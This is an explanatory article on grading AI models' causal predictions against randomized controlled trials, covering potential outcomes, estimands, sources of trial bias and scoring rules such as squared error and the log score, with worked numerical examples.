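# Scoring AI causal predictions against randomized trial results

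## What a randomized trial can and cannot show

A causal prediction is a statement about what will change if someone acts, such as how many more patients will recover if doctors prescribe a drug, or how many more people will vote if a campaign sends them a letter. Large language models, the AI systems that answer questions in ordinary prose, make such predictions whenever users ask for them. The standard way to check these predictions is a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers assign people by chance to two or more groups, called arms, give each arm a different treatment and compare what happens. Scoring an AI causal prediction against a trial means computing how well the predicted effect agrees with the effect the trial measured.

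Scoring AI predictions against trial results is complicated because a trial measures only some of the quantities that people ask about. A trial of a sleeping pill estimates, with some error, the pill's average effect on the few hundred people who joined. A woman who asks an AI system whether the pill will work for her wants to know its effect on her, which may differ from that average. Statisticians use different terms for these quantities.

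### Potential outcomes

Suppose a patient with an infection could take either a drug or a placebo. Her two potential outcomes are her health a month later if she takes the drug and her health a month later if she takes the placebo. The drug's individual effect on her is the first minus the second. If recovery counts as 1 and continued illness as 0, her individual effect is 1 if she would recover only with the drug (the drug helps her), −1 if she would recover only with the placebo (the drug harms her), and 0 if she would end up the same either way. This effect is defined relative to the placebo. As Holland stresses in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause.

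The average effect is the mean of the individual effects across a defined population. A subgroup effect is the mean of the individual effects among people who share stated characteristics, such as being over 65.

A treatment can have an average effect of zero and still change what happens to individuals. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example with an invented population of 20 relatives of Zeus, listing both potential outcomes for each person. Ten die if all 20 receive a heart transplant, and ten die if none does. The average effect is zero, but the transplant kills six people and saves six others.

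Nobody has such a table for real people because of what Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Y_t(u) is the outcome of a unit u under the treatment, and Y_c(u) is its outcome under the control. An observer can record only one of these values for a given unit, and so can never observe the treatment's effect on that unit. In Holland's example, a fourth grader could spend the year on a new arithmetic program or on the usual one, and she takes a test at the end. We can see her score after the program she took, but never the score she would have had after the other.

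### Why random assignment works

Holland's way round the problem for populations rests on one line of algebra. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

E(Y_t − Y_c) = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c)

No one can observe both outcomes for the same person, as the left side requires, but the two averages on the right side can come from different people. One group takes the drug and provides information about E(Y_t), and another takes the placebo and provides it about E(Y_c).

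Comparing two groups shows a treatment's average effect only if each group can stand in for the whole population. In the Zeus example, 13 relatives receive a transplant and seven of them die (54%), while three of the seven who go without die (43%). This makes transplants look harmful, although their average effect is zero, because the transplant group was sicker from the start. Nine of its 13 patients were in critical condition, compared with three of the seven others.

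If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, the assignment has nothing to do with how sick a person is or with any other fact about her, including her two potential outcomes. Neither arm is then systematically sicker than the other. Suppose a population has four people, where A and D recover only with the drug, B recovers either way and C recovers neither way. The individual effects for A, B, C and D are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the average effect is 0.5. A trial that gives the drug to two of the four at random has six possible treatment groups.

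| Who gets the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| A, D | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, C | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| B, D | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| C, D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The six differences average 0.5, which is the true average effect. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Any single trial may miss the true effect, but random assignment does not push the result in either direction. This holds for the people in the trial, and for the population they came from if the researchers sampled it at random. It assumes that participants follow their assignment and stay until the end, which is only approximately true in real trials.

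### The error in a trial result

Four of the six lotteries in the table give the wrong answer, and a real trial runs only one lottery. The effect that a trial reports, called the trial estimate, therefore equals the true effect plus an error. The standard error is the typical size of that error.

Take a trial with 100 patients, 50 in each arm. With the drug 30 recover (60%), and without it 20 do (40%). The estimate is 20 percentage points. For a difference between two proportions the standard error is

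√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.098,

or about 10 points. To halve it, the researchers would need four times as many patients.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from roughly 1 point to 39. If researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them would contain the true effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% applies to the long run of intervals, not to any single one. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

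The P value is the probability of a result at least as far from the test hypothesis as the one observed, if that hypothesis and every other assumption in the analysis were correct. The usual test hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, and for this trial P is about 0.04. This does not mean there is a 4% chance that the drug does nothing, because the calculation assumes that it does nothing. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is 0.05 or less. If 29 patients had recovered with the drug instead of 30, P would have been about 0.07 and the result "nonsignificant", on nearly the same evidence. Greenland and colleagues warn against reading a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect.

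Power is the probability that a trial reaches significance if the effect has a given size. If the drug truly raises recovery from 40% to 60%, a trial with 50 patients per arm has a power of about 53%, and one with 100 per arm has about 82%. An AI system could therefore predict the drug's effect exactly and still be wrong nearly half the time when it predicts that the smaller trial will reach significance.

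### One trial result, two different drugs

Larger trials reduce sampling error but not the fundamental problem of causal inference. Suppose a trial of the same drug is so large that sampling error is negligible, and that 60% of patients recover with the drug and 40% without it. Here are two worlds that would produce this result.

| Type of patient | No-harm world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with the drug (helped) | 20% | 60% |
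| Recovers only without the drug (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Recovers either way | 40% | 0% |
| Recovers neither way | 40% | 0% |
| Recovery in the drug arm | 60% | 60% |
| Recovery in the placebo arm | 40% | 40% |

In the no-harm world the drug helps one patient in five and has no effect on the rest, while in the mixed world it helps or harms every patient. A trial observes only the bottom two rows, which are the same in both worlds.

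Suppose one AI system predicts before the trial that the drug will help 20% of patients and harm none, while another predicts that it will help 60% and harm the other 40%. A doctor would want to know which is right. But both predictions imply that 60% of patients recover with the drug and 40% without it, so any score computed from the trial rates them equally. Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that, outside degenerate cases, even unlimited data cannot determine the share of patients harmed. The two recovery rates do limit that share, in this example to between 0% and 40%.

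The same holds for outcomes on a scale, such as blood pressure. A trial can show how widely blood pressure varies in each arm, but not how widely the drug's effect varies from person to person. That depends on how each person's blood pressure with the drug relates to their blood pressure without it, and nobody observes both. We can therefore use a trial to score only predictions about the distribution of outcomes in each arm.

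If a scoring method preferred one of the two answers, the preference would have to come from outside the trial, for instance from a biological argument that the drug cannot hurt anyone. Even if the argument were good, it would still be an assumption that the trial had not tested. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) makes this point about the probability that a patient benefits, which even a randomized trial cannot determine exactly without strong and untestable assumptions.

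Medical language makes it easy to claim more than this. Trial reports often label patients who improve past some threshold "responders", and an AI system that has read such reports may well write that 60% of patients respond to the drug. In the no-harm world, two thirds of those "responders" would have recovered on the placebo. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, an article on Alzheimer's trials, adds that a trivially small benefit can move borderline patients past the threshold, creating a difference in responder rates even though no one has benefited much.

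Researchers disagree about whether doctors need the pairing to choose a treatment. Judea Pearl and collaborators hold that a decision should take account of both the outcome that happened and the one that did not. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". One reason for concern, given in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), is that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactual harm will in general let more people die. In the mixed world, if we read recovery as survival, the drug saves 60 of every 100 patients and kills 40. Under a rule that gives a death caused by the drug twice the weight of a death prevented, the drug scores 60 − 80 = −20 and is withheld, so 40 patients survive instead of 60.

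*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) re-examines an example that Mueller and Pearl had offered as a case where only counterfactual analysis could detect a harmful treatment. It shows that ordinary analysis also detects the harm when it uses the same data, and proves that the two analyses always agree under Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions. If that is right, a doctor can detect a harmful treatment without reasoning about how each patient's outcomes with and without treatment are paired, provided that she also uses the relevant data from outside the trial. A trial still cannot check an AI's claims about that pairing.

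### Giving one person both treatments

Giving the same person the drug this month and the placebo next month can show the drug's effect on that person only under two assumptions. Holland illustrates them with someone who flicks a light switch on and off and reasonably believes she knows what it does. The room must behave the same whenever she tries the switch (temporal stability), and trying one position must not change what happens in the other (causal transience). She learns much less if the light has been flickering all evening, because the first assumption is then doubtful.

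A crossover trial applies this to patients. Each participant receives both treatments, one after the other, usually with a gap to let the first wear off. *Causal Inference* gives three conditions under which the difference between the two periods equals a person's individual effect. The first period's treatment must not affect the second period's outcome, and both the person's treatment effect and her outcome without treatment must be the same in each period. These conditions rule out treatments such as heart transplants and outcomes such as death. They also rule out the infection in the 60/40 example, because a patient who has recovered in March has no infection to treat in April.

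Even where a crossover trial is possible, switching each patient only once doesn't separate her treatment effect from her ordinary ups and downs. A single-patient (N-of-1) trial alternates treatments many times in one person, typically in random order and without telling her which she is taking. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a trial also estimates an average, taken over the chance events that happen to one person with her particular characteristics. That average need not equal her effect on any given day. The two would be equal if only the treatment affected her outcome, but then her score would be exactly the same every day on the same treatment, and repeated measurements can show that it isn't.

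If a patient's condition is stable and the treatment has no effect after she stops taking it, the difference between her mean on the drug and her mean off it is an unbiased estimate of her average effect. Its standard error depends on the number of days, not the number of patients. If her pain score has a day-to-day standard deviation of 2 points, 40 days with half of them on the drug give a standard error of 2 / √(40 × 0.25), or about 0.6 points. A patient whose pain fluctuates twice as much needs four times as many days for the same standard error.

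Some treatments violate these assumptions completely. Piccininni and colleagues point out that two vaccines that each give lifelong immunity cannot be compared in one person, because the second can have no visible effect after the first. *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* simulated a milder violation, in which the effects of earlier treatment linger. This raised the rate of false positives in crossover trials and raised it more in N-of-1 trials, although N-of-1 trials were better at detecting real effects. Repeated designs suit chronic pain, sleep disorders and other stable conditions whose treatments act and wear off quickly. Even for these conditions they are rare, which *Response heterogeneity*, an article on psychiatry and chronic pain, attributes to their length, cost and sometimes ethics.

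### Which AI answers a trial can grade

AI systems give causal answers of several sorts, often within the same reply.

| Kind of answer | Example | What can grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | "The drug raises recovery by 20 points in adults with this infection." | A trial in that population, within its standard error |
| Subgroup effect | "It raises recovery by 30 points in people over 65." | The same trial, if it enrolled enough people over 65 |
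| Effect on a named individual | "It will work for you." | No ordinary trial; a repeated single-patient trial can grade her average effect if her condition is stable and the treatment reversible |
| Policy for a place | "This reading program will raise first-grade scores in the state." | A trial among first graders in that state; a trial elsewhere only with further assumptions |

Predictions for a subgroup, such as people over 65, can be scored because its members were also randomly assigned, so they form a smaller trial within the larger one. But the smaller sample makes the estimate less precise. If a quarter of the 100 patients in the earlier example are over 65, the standard error for them alone is about 20 points, as large as the effect. Scoring predicted differences between people requires separate methods.

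Whether a randomized trial can test a prediction about one patient depends largely on the wording. "Your chance of recovery is 60% with the drug and 40% without" is also a claim about everyone who shares the facts she gave the system, so a trial with enough such people can test it. "The drug will cure you, and without it you would stay ill" is a claim about what would happen to her in each case. If she takes the drug and recovers, her recovery doesn't show whether she would have stayed ill without it, so it doesn't show that the drug cured her.

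Some policy questions are about an average effect, and others are about an individual effect. In an example from Holland, a state education director wants the best reading program for all first graders in the state. Her question is about an average over many children, and a trial that randomly assigns some of them to each program answers it, provided that one child's program does not affect another child's reading. When people do affect one another, as when trained job applicants take jobs that others would have filled, the average effect in a small trial can differ from the effect of treating everyone. Researchers can then randomly assign whole schools or towns. But if the question is what a law will do to one state's economy next year, the predicted effect is an individual effect, like a treatment's effect on one patient, because the state will either pass the law or not and its economy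 will take only one course.

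## Turning a causal answer into a statement a trial can grade

An AI system might tell a user that semaglutide, a weight-loss injection, "would help patients with heart disease". No trial can grade this answer because too many results would fit it. The drug would help if it prevented heart attacks, but also if it prevented none and only let patients climb the stairs without stopping. If it did neither in patients with diabetes, the system may have meant patients without diabetes. Before the answer can be scored, someone has to rewrite it so that a number from a trial could show it to be wrong.

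### Writing the answer as an estimand

Statisticians call the exact quantity being estimated an estimand. In 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, finalized E9(R1), a guideline on how to write one. The US Food and Drug Administration's version, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), defines an estimand by its population, the treatments to compare, an outcome for each patient, a way of handling events such as a patient stopping the drug, and a summary measure. Here is the semaglutide answer in that form.

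| Part | Loose answer | Answer a trial can grade |
|---|---|---|
| Population | "patients with heart disease" | People aged 45 or over with a body mass index of at least 27 and a past heart attack, past stroke or symptomatic peripheral arterial disease, but no diabetes |
| Treatments | "this drug" | Semaglutide, 2.4 mg a week, on top of usual care, against placebo on top of usual care |
| Outcome and time | "help" | A heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular causes within 40 months |
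| Later events | Not mentioned | Everyone counts in the arm they were assigned to, even if they stop the drug; anyone who first dies of another cause counts as having had no event |
| Summary | Not mentioned | Difference in the percentage of people with an event |

The right-hand column is modelled on SELECT, a trial of 17,604 people whose entry criteria appear in the *CVOT Summit Report 2023*. *Evaluating the Cardiovascular Benefits of Innovator Semaglutide 2.4 mg* gives a median follow-up of about 40 months, and *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists* reports that 6.5% of the semaglutide arm and 8.0% of the placebo arm had an event. A prediction of "about 1.5 percentage points fewer" would have been right, and "about 5 points fewer" would have been wrong.

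Questions about field experiments in economics need the same detail. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had AI models write forecasting questions from researchers' public study plans. One question, about a pricing experiment, was how many percentage points assignment to any of eight treatment arms, pooled, changes a visitor's probability of buying something, compared with a named control group. The models produced 14,103 questions for 39 papers, but only 5,307 had a matching result in the papers, and 1,459 passed the later checks. Even a precise question may go ungraded because the researchers never report that number, or report it for a different group or period.

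### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Suppose an AI system claims that tirzepatide, a drug related to semaglutide, prevents heart attacks and strokes in people with type 2 diabetes, but doesn't say compared with what. The SURPASS-CVOT trial compared tirzepatide with dulaglutide, an older drug that had itself reduced such events. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Dual Incretin Therapies* reports that tirzepatide was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse than dulaglutide by more than a margin fixed in advance. A small difference between two effective drugs doesn't refute the claim if the system meant "compared with placebo". If it meant "better than existing drugs", a placebo trial could support the claim even if it were wrong.

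The treatment also includes whatever else patients receive. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* makes this point about online therapy programs, which may be only one part of a regimen that includes antidepressants. In SELECT, about 90% of patients were on lipid-lowering drugs and 86% on drugs that stop platelets from clumping, so its result cannot directly grade a claim about people who take neither.

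If a prediction doesn't specify a time point, the system's defenders can excuse a failure by saying that the benefit needed longer to appear. An accurate prediction can also be graded as wrong. If events in SELECT had occurred at a steady rate, the difference after one year would have been about 0.5 percentage points, so a forecast of 1.5 points that was accurate at 40 months would have been about three times too large at 12 months.

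The hardest part to specify is what happens when patients don't follow the plan. Suppose a drug raises recovery from 40% to 60% in people who take it, but a quarter of patients stop on the first day and gain nothing. The effect of taking the drug is 20 points, while the effect of being assigned it is only about 15. E9(R1) defines "intercurrent events" as events after treatment starts that change what an outcome measurement means or whether it exists, such as stopping treatment, taking an additional drug, or dying. Cro, Kahan and colleagues found such events in 242 of 255 trials (*Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, 2022).

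The guideline offers five ways to handle them. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* gives the example of a pain trial in which some patients also take an extra painkiller.

| Strategy | What happens to a patient who takes the extra painkiller |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Her pain score counts as it is |
| Hypothetical | Statisticians estimate the score she would have had without the painkiller |
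| Composite | Taking the painkiller becomes part of the outcome, for instance as a treatment failure |
| While on treatment | Only her scores before the painkiller count |
| Principal stratum | The analysis concerns only patients who would not need the painkiller, for example under either treatment |

In a hypothetical trial with 100 patients per arm, 60 patients on the drug have relief after four weeks, eight of them with the extra painkiller. On placebo, 50 have relief, 25 of them with the extra painkiller. Under the treatment-policy strategy the drug's effect is 60 − 50 = 10 points. If taking the painkiller counts as failure, it is 52 − 25 = 27 points. If a system predicted 25 points without specifying how to treat painkiller use, its error would be 15 points by the first measure and 2 by the second. A trial can grade a prediction under the principal-stratum strategy only with extra assumptions,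 because nobody can observe whether a patient would have needed the painkiller in the other arm.

It is often unclear from a trial report which strategy the researchers used. In a trial of baricitinib for eczema, the investigators analysed all patients in their randomly assigned arms, which looks like treatment policy. But Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands*, point out that the investigators excluded data from after a patient stopped the drug or received rescue therapy, and that their statistical model in effect estimated the missing results as if neither had happened. The published effect is therefore the effect if nobody stopped the drug or needed rescue therapy. In a diabetes trial that Cro and colleagues cite, the effect of weekly rather than daily insulin on a blood-sugar measure was −0.18 percentage points if everyone had kept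 to the treatment and −0.09 regardless of what they took, although both confidence intervals included zero.

Cro and colleagues reviewed 255 trials and found that none stated its full estimand. They could work it out for only 46%. Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2021) found in *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials* that none of 50 trial protocols stated it and that 74% did not contain enough information to infer it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that the experts who revised the reporting guideline for randomized trials considered requiring estimands but did not reach consensus. A grader will therefore often have to reconstruct the estimand from a trial's statistical methods, and sometimes that will be impossible.

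Trials that randomize whole schools or towns add another ambiguity, and the *CRT-Estimands Framework* extends E9(R1) to deal with it. Say a reading program raises scores by 2 points in a school of 900 pupils and by 10 points in a school of 100. The average gain per pupil is 2.8 points, while the average per school is 6. In 63% of the trials reviewed in *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, the reviewers could not tell which average the researchers wanted.

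### Relative and absolute effects

SELECT's headline result was a hazard ratio of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.90. The hazard is the rate at which events occur among people who have not yet had one, so patients on semaglutide had events at about 80% of the placebo rate. If this ratio stays constant over time, it converts to a risk as follows:

risk with drug = 1 − (1 − risk without drug)^0.80

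| Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Reduction in percentage points | People treated to prevent one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.4 | about 250 |
| 8% (as in SELECT) | 6.5% | 1.5 | about 65 |
| 20% | 16.3% | 3.7 | about 27 |

"Cuts events by a fifth" and "prevents four events per 1,000 people" can describe the same effect in low-risk patients. A system that correctly predicts a hazard ratio of 0.80 but predicts a placebo risk of 8% will forecast a 1.5-percentage-point reduction in risk. If the placebo risk in the trial is 20%, the actual reduction is 3.7 points, more than twice the forecast. If the same system overestimated a patient's risk without the drug, it could badly mislead her about her benefit.

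Odds ratios cause similar confusion. In the earlier example where recovery rises from 40% to 60%, the difference is 20 percentage points, the risk ratio is 1.5, and the odds ratio, which compares recoveries per non-recovery, is 2.25. The simplest fix is to ask the AI system for the expected risk in each arm, because a grader can calculate all three measures from those two numbers.

### Direction, significance, size or a distribution

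The loosest answer a trial can grade is a direction, such as "fewer events with the drug". *A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this form in one task, predicting which arm of a trial would have the higher proportion of serious adverse events. A separate task was to predict that proportion in the control arm. A direction score gives the same credit for a reduction of 0.1 points as for one of 10. If a drug does nothing, sampling error alone decides which arm has fewer events, so a prediction has an even chance of being graded correct.

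Many systems instead predict whether a result will be statistically significant. CT Open, a live platform that collects predictions of drug-trial results before they become public, uses only this form. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three classes of question.

| Class | What it asks | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | Whether the treatment is significantly better than the comparator | A clot-dissolving drug injected into a coronary artery, against placebo | No |
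| Comparative Effect | Whether the treatment is significantly better, significantly worse or not significantly different | Body-wide side effects of two pneumococcal vaccines | No significant difference |
| Endpoint | Whether the trial, or at least one of its arms, meets the endpoint | Two doses of a lung drug, judged by flare-ups, respiratory hospital admissions and deaths | No arm did |

As the earlier power calculations showed, a significance label reflects the size of the trial as well as the drug's effect, so "no significant difference" need not mean that two treatments are equal. The labels can also be unbalanced. In CT Open's Summer 2025 test set, 46 of the 49 Comparative Effect questions had the answer "no significant difference", so a system that always gave that answer would be right 94% of the time. CT Open's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each of the three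 answers, would give that system only 33%. But only one question had the answer "significantly worse", so getting it right or wrong changes a system's score by 33 points.

The labels can be wrong. To check the answers to Comparative Effect questions, Wang and colleagues instructed a language model to treat overlapping confidence intervals in the two arms as showing no significant difference. But intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. If the arms average 10 and 13 points, each with a standard error of 1, their 95% intervals run from about 8 to 12 and from about 11 to 15, yet the difference has a P value of about 0.03. It is unclear how many answers this rule affected, but a physician-scientist who checked 100 of CT Open's answers against the reported results judged 99 of them accurate.

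A numerical effect, such as "15 percentage points more recoveries", avoids these problems, but the system also needs to give a probability distribution to show its uncertainty. Vivalt asked AI models for a mean and for the 10th and 90th percentiles, which form a range that should contain the result 80% of the time.

The question must also specify whether the distribution should describe the true effect or the trial estimate. Suppose a system predicts a true effect of about 15 points, with a standard deviation of 5. Its 80% range for the true effect is roughly 9 to 21 points. With a trial standard error of 10, the 80% range for the trial estimate is wider, at roughly 1 to 29 points. If a grader compares the trial estimate with the narrower range, the system will look overconfident even if its prediction is reasonable. Vivalt's instructions avoided this by telling the models to allow for both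 uncertainty about the true effect and noise in the trial estimate.

The simpler forms can be calculated from a distribution. In this example, the system should give a 91% chance that the trial estimate favors the drug and only about a 34% chance that the result is significant. If the system reports only "not significant", readers can't tell that it thinks the drug probably works. CT Open asks its language models for probabilities but grades only the most likely option, so an answer given with 51% confidence scores the same as one given with 99%.

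### When the trial is a poor answer key

Random assignment protects a comparison at the start of a trial, but later events such as dropout can bias it. A patient who stops taking her pills but still attends appointments provides an outcome, and the estimand specifies how to use it. If she leaves the study altogether, her outcome is missing. Suppose each arm has 100 patients and half of them recover, so the drug has no effect, but 20 of the unrecovered patients in the drug arm leave because of side effects. Among those who remain, 50 out of 80 recover, or 62.5%, against 50% on placebo, so the drug seems to raise the recovery rate by 12.5 percentage points.

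A grader can test how much the missing data matters by assuming first that none of the missing patients recovered, and then that all did. Here the effect ranges from 0 to 20 points, so the trial neither confirms nor refutes a prediction of 10 points, and a grader shouldn't use it to mark that prediction wrong.

Unblinding introduces a different bias. Patients who believe they are on the drug may report less pain because they expect to feel less. If this belief lowers reported pain by 1 point on a ten-point scale, and is held by 80% of the drug arm and 30% of the placebo arm, a drug with no effect on pain will appear to reduce it by half a point. Semaglutide is hard to blind because patients notice that they are losing weight, but guessing their treatment can do little to change whether a doctor records a death.

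Stopping a trial early for benefit exaggerates the estimated effect. Suppose a drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points, and a monitoring committee examines the data when the standard error is also 10 points. If the committee stops the trial only for a significant benefit, the estimate must be at least about 20 points. Every trial that stops at this look will therefore report roughly twice the true effect or more, and an AI system that correctly predicted 10 will seem to have greatly underestimated it. Committees usually require stronger evidence than P < 0.05 at an early look, which guards against false alarms but makes the exaggeration larger when a trial does stop. SELECT was event-driven, meaning it was designed to run until a set number of events had occurred. Ending on schedule doesn't cause the same problem, because the total number of events gives little information about which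 arm is ahead.

Researchers can also switch outcomes, presenting a favorable secondary result as the main finding in place of the outcome they had planned to report. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten independent outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will differ significantly between the arms by luck. An AI system that correctly predicted no effect on the planned outcome would then be marked wrong if it were graded against the published main finding. CT Open reduces this risk by writing its questions from the trial's registration, before anyone sees the results.

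Before accepting a trial as the grader, check that:

1. its population, treatments, outcome and time point match those in the prediction;
2. the researchers registered that outcome before they saw any results, and reported it;
3. they handled stopped treatment, extra drugs and deaths in the way the prediction assumes;
4. the grade stays the same under the best and worst assumptions about missing patients;
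5. the trial was blinded, or its outcome is one that expectations can hardly affect;
6. the trial ended as planned and not because of a promising early result;
7. the report gives an effect in each arm with a standard error or confidence interval, and not only a verdict.

A grader who applied the third condition strictly would reject more than half of the trials that Cro and colleagues reviewed, all from leading medical journals. The grader can reasonably relax it when few patients stopped treatment or died, since the different strategies then give similar answers. Whoever makes these decisions should not know what the AI system predicted, or they may be tempted to find fault with trials that contradict the prediction. Vivalt, for example, withheld the forecasts and their errors from the reviews that matched questions to results.

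## Grading a predicted average effect

Suppose an AI system predicts that a drug will raise patients' scores on a memory test by 5 points, and a trial with the same estimand reports 2.5 points with a standard error of 2. The prediction missed by 2.5 points, but sampling error alone could easily produce a miss of that size. A grader can't tell from this one trial how much of the miss is the system's error. Over many trials, a grader can separate the system's error from sampling error, because sampling error adds a predictable amount to the average squared miss.

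### What sampling error adds to the score

Call the true effect in the trial's population τ, the prediction p and the trial estimate T. Then T = τ + e, where e is the sampling error, with mean zero and standard deviation s, the trial's standard error. The squared miss is

(p − T)² = (p − τ)² − 2(p − τ)e + e²

Now average this over all the ways the random assignment could have turned out. The first term doesn't change. The middle term averages zero, because e averages zero and the system made its prediction without knowing e. The last term averages s². So

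E(p − T)² = (p − τ)² + s²

Grading on this trial adds the same s² to every system's expected score, so the system closer to the true effect has the lower expected score. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the same algebra to show that a model trained on noisy human ratings can still learn the average rating.

Say the true effect is 4 and s is 2. System A predicts 5 and system B predicts 1.

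| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error from the true effect | 1 | 9 |
| Added by sampling error | 4 | 4 |
| Expected squared miss | 5 | 13 |

Prediction A is much better than prediction B, but B looks better in any trial whose estimate falls below 3, the midpoint between the two predictions. This happens in about 31% of trials.

Suppose the true effect is 4, A predicts 5, B predicts 1, and each trial's estimate T has a standard error of 2. B's squared error against T minus A's is 8T − 24, which averages 8 with a standard deviation of 16. Over n such trials the average difference has a standard error of 16/√n, so the expected difference of 8 equals two standard errors at 16 trials. Even then, there is a 2% chance that B has the lower average squared error. In general the number of trials needed is 16s²d²/g², where s is the standard error of each trial's estimate, d is the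 difference between the two predictions, and g is the difference between their squared errors from the true effect. If the standard error were 4, 64 trials would be needed. If it were still 2 but B had predicted 2.8, B's squared error from the true effect would be 1.44 against A's 1, and 1,600 trials would be needed.

The decomposition also gives an estimate of a system's average squared error against the true effect. If A's squared miss averages 5 over many trials, each with a standard error of 2, subtracting the squared standard error of 4 leaves an estimate of 1. This works only for averages. In a single trial that reports 5.5, A's squared miss is 0.25, and subtracting 4 gives −3.75, which is impossible for a squared error.

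The result depends on two assumptions about e. First, the trial must be unbiased. If poor blinding adds 1 point to every estimate, A, which predicted 5, gets the best expected score even though the true effect is 4. Running more trials with the same flaw would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Second, the prediction must be independent of e. A system that has read the published result and repeats it has a squared miss of zero, although its squared error from the true effect averages s².

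The count of 16 also assumes separate trials. Many experiments compare several treatments with one control group, and if that group does badly by chance, every treatment looks better than it is. With arms of equal size, half the variance of each estimate comes from the control group. If A and B each made the same prediction for every arm of one such experiment, the gap between A and B would never exceed about 0.7 standard errors, however many arms it had. A grader should therefore count experiments as well as effects.

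### Squared error, absolute error and weights

Absolute error, the size of the miss without squaring, is easier to read because it is in the units of the outcome. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) used it to grade language models on a randomized experiment, taking the observed effect as the true one. But sampling error adds more to the expected absolute error of accurate predictions than of inaccurate ones. When s is 2, it adds 1.6 points for an exact prediction and only about 0.1 for a prediction 3 points off.

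Noise in trial estimates can reverse a ranking based on mean absolute error. Suppose one system predicts half of all effects exactly and is wrong by 3 points on the rest, while another is always wrong by 1.6 points. The first has the lower mean absolute error, 1.5 against 1.6. But when both are graded against trial estimates with a standard error of 2, the first system's mean absolute error is about 2.36 and the second's is about 2.08. The second system has the lower expected squared error whether the grader uses the true effects or the trial estimates, and the expected gap is the same in both cases.

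Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, proved that when an unbiased but noisy measurement replaces the true value, the expected gap between two forecasts' scores stays the same only for Bregman losses, a family that includes squared error. In their simulations, the problems with other scores got worse as the sample grew. They also found that more precise measurements make it easier to tell forecasts apart. For US economic growth, the advantage of recent forecasts over older ones was clearer with a more accurate measure of growth.

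Squared error and absolute error also reward different answers. If a system assigns a 90% chance to a drug doing nothing and a 10% chance to it adding 20 points, its best answer is the mean, 2, under squared error and the median, 0, under absolute error. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) therefore recommends announcing the score in advance or asking for a specific quantity, such as the mean.

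A plain average of squared misses is sensitive to small trials. A trial with a standard error of 10 adds about 100 to everyone's squared miss on average, while one with a standard error of 2 adds about 4, so luck in a few small trials can decide the ranking. Dividing each squared miss by the trial's squared standard error solves this, because each trial's noise then contributes 1 on average. A system that predicted every true effect exactly would score about 1. However, the weighted score mostly reflects accuracy on large trials. The grader's weights must not depend on the results.

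### Scoring a forecast distribution

In an earlier example, a system predicted a true effect of 15 points with a standard deviation of 5. Graders score such forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a score that a forecaster optimizes, in expectation, by stating the probabilities it believes. One such rule is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result. For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation σ, and a result x, it is

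log σ + (x − m)² / 2σ² + 0.92

Lower scores are better. The first term rewards narrow forecasts, and the second punishes misses that are large relative to the forecast's width.

As the earlier example showed, a forecast of the true effect looks overconfident when a grader compares it directly with a trial estimate. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, showed for weather forecasts that when observations contain errors, ordinary proper scores favor good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. Suppose true effects in cases like this one do have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5, as the system predicts, and each trial has a standard error of 10. Here are the expected log scores if the system reports its uncertainty accurately, understates it or overstates it.

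| Reported standard deviation | Result treated as exact | Forecast widened for trial error | Ferro's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (overconfident) | 63.42 | 3.85 | 13.42 |
| 5 (honest) | 5.03 | 3.83 | 3.03 |
| 11.2 (too cautious) | 3.83 | 3.90 | 3.43 |

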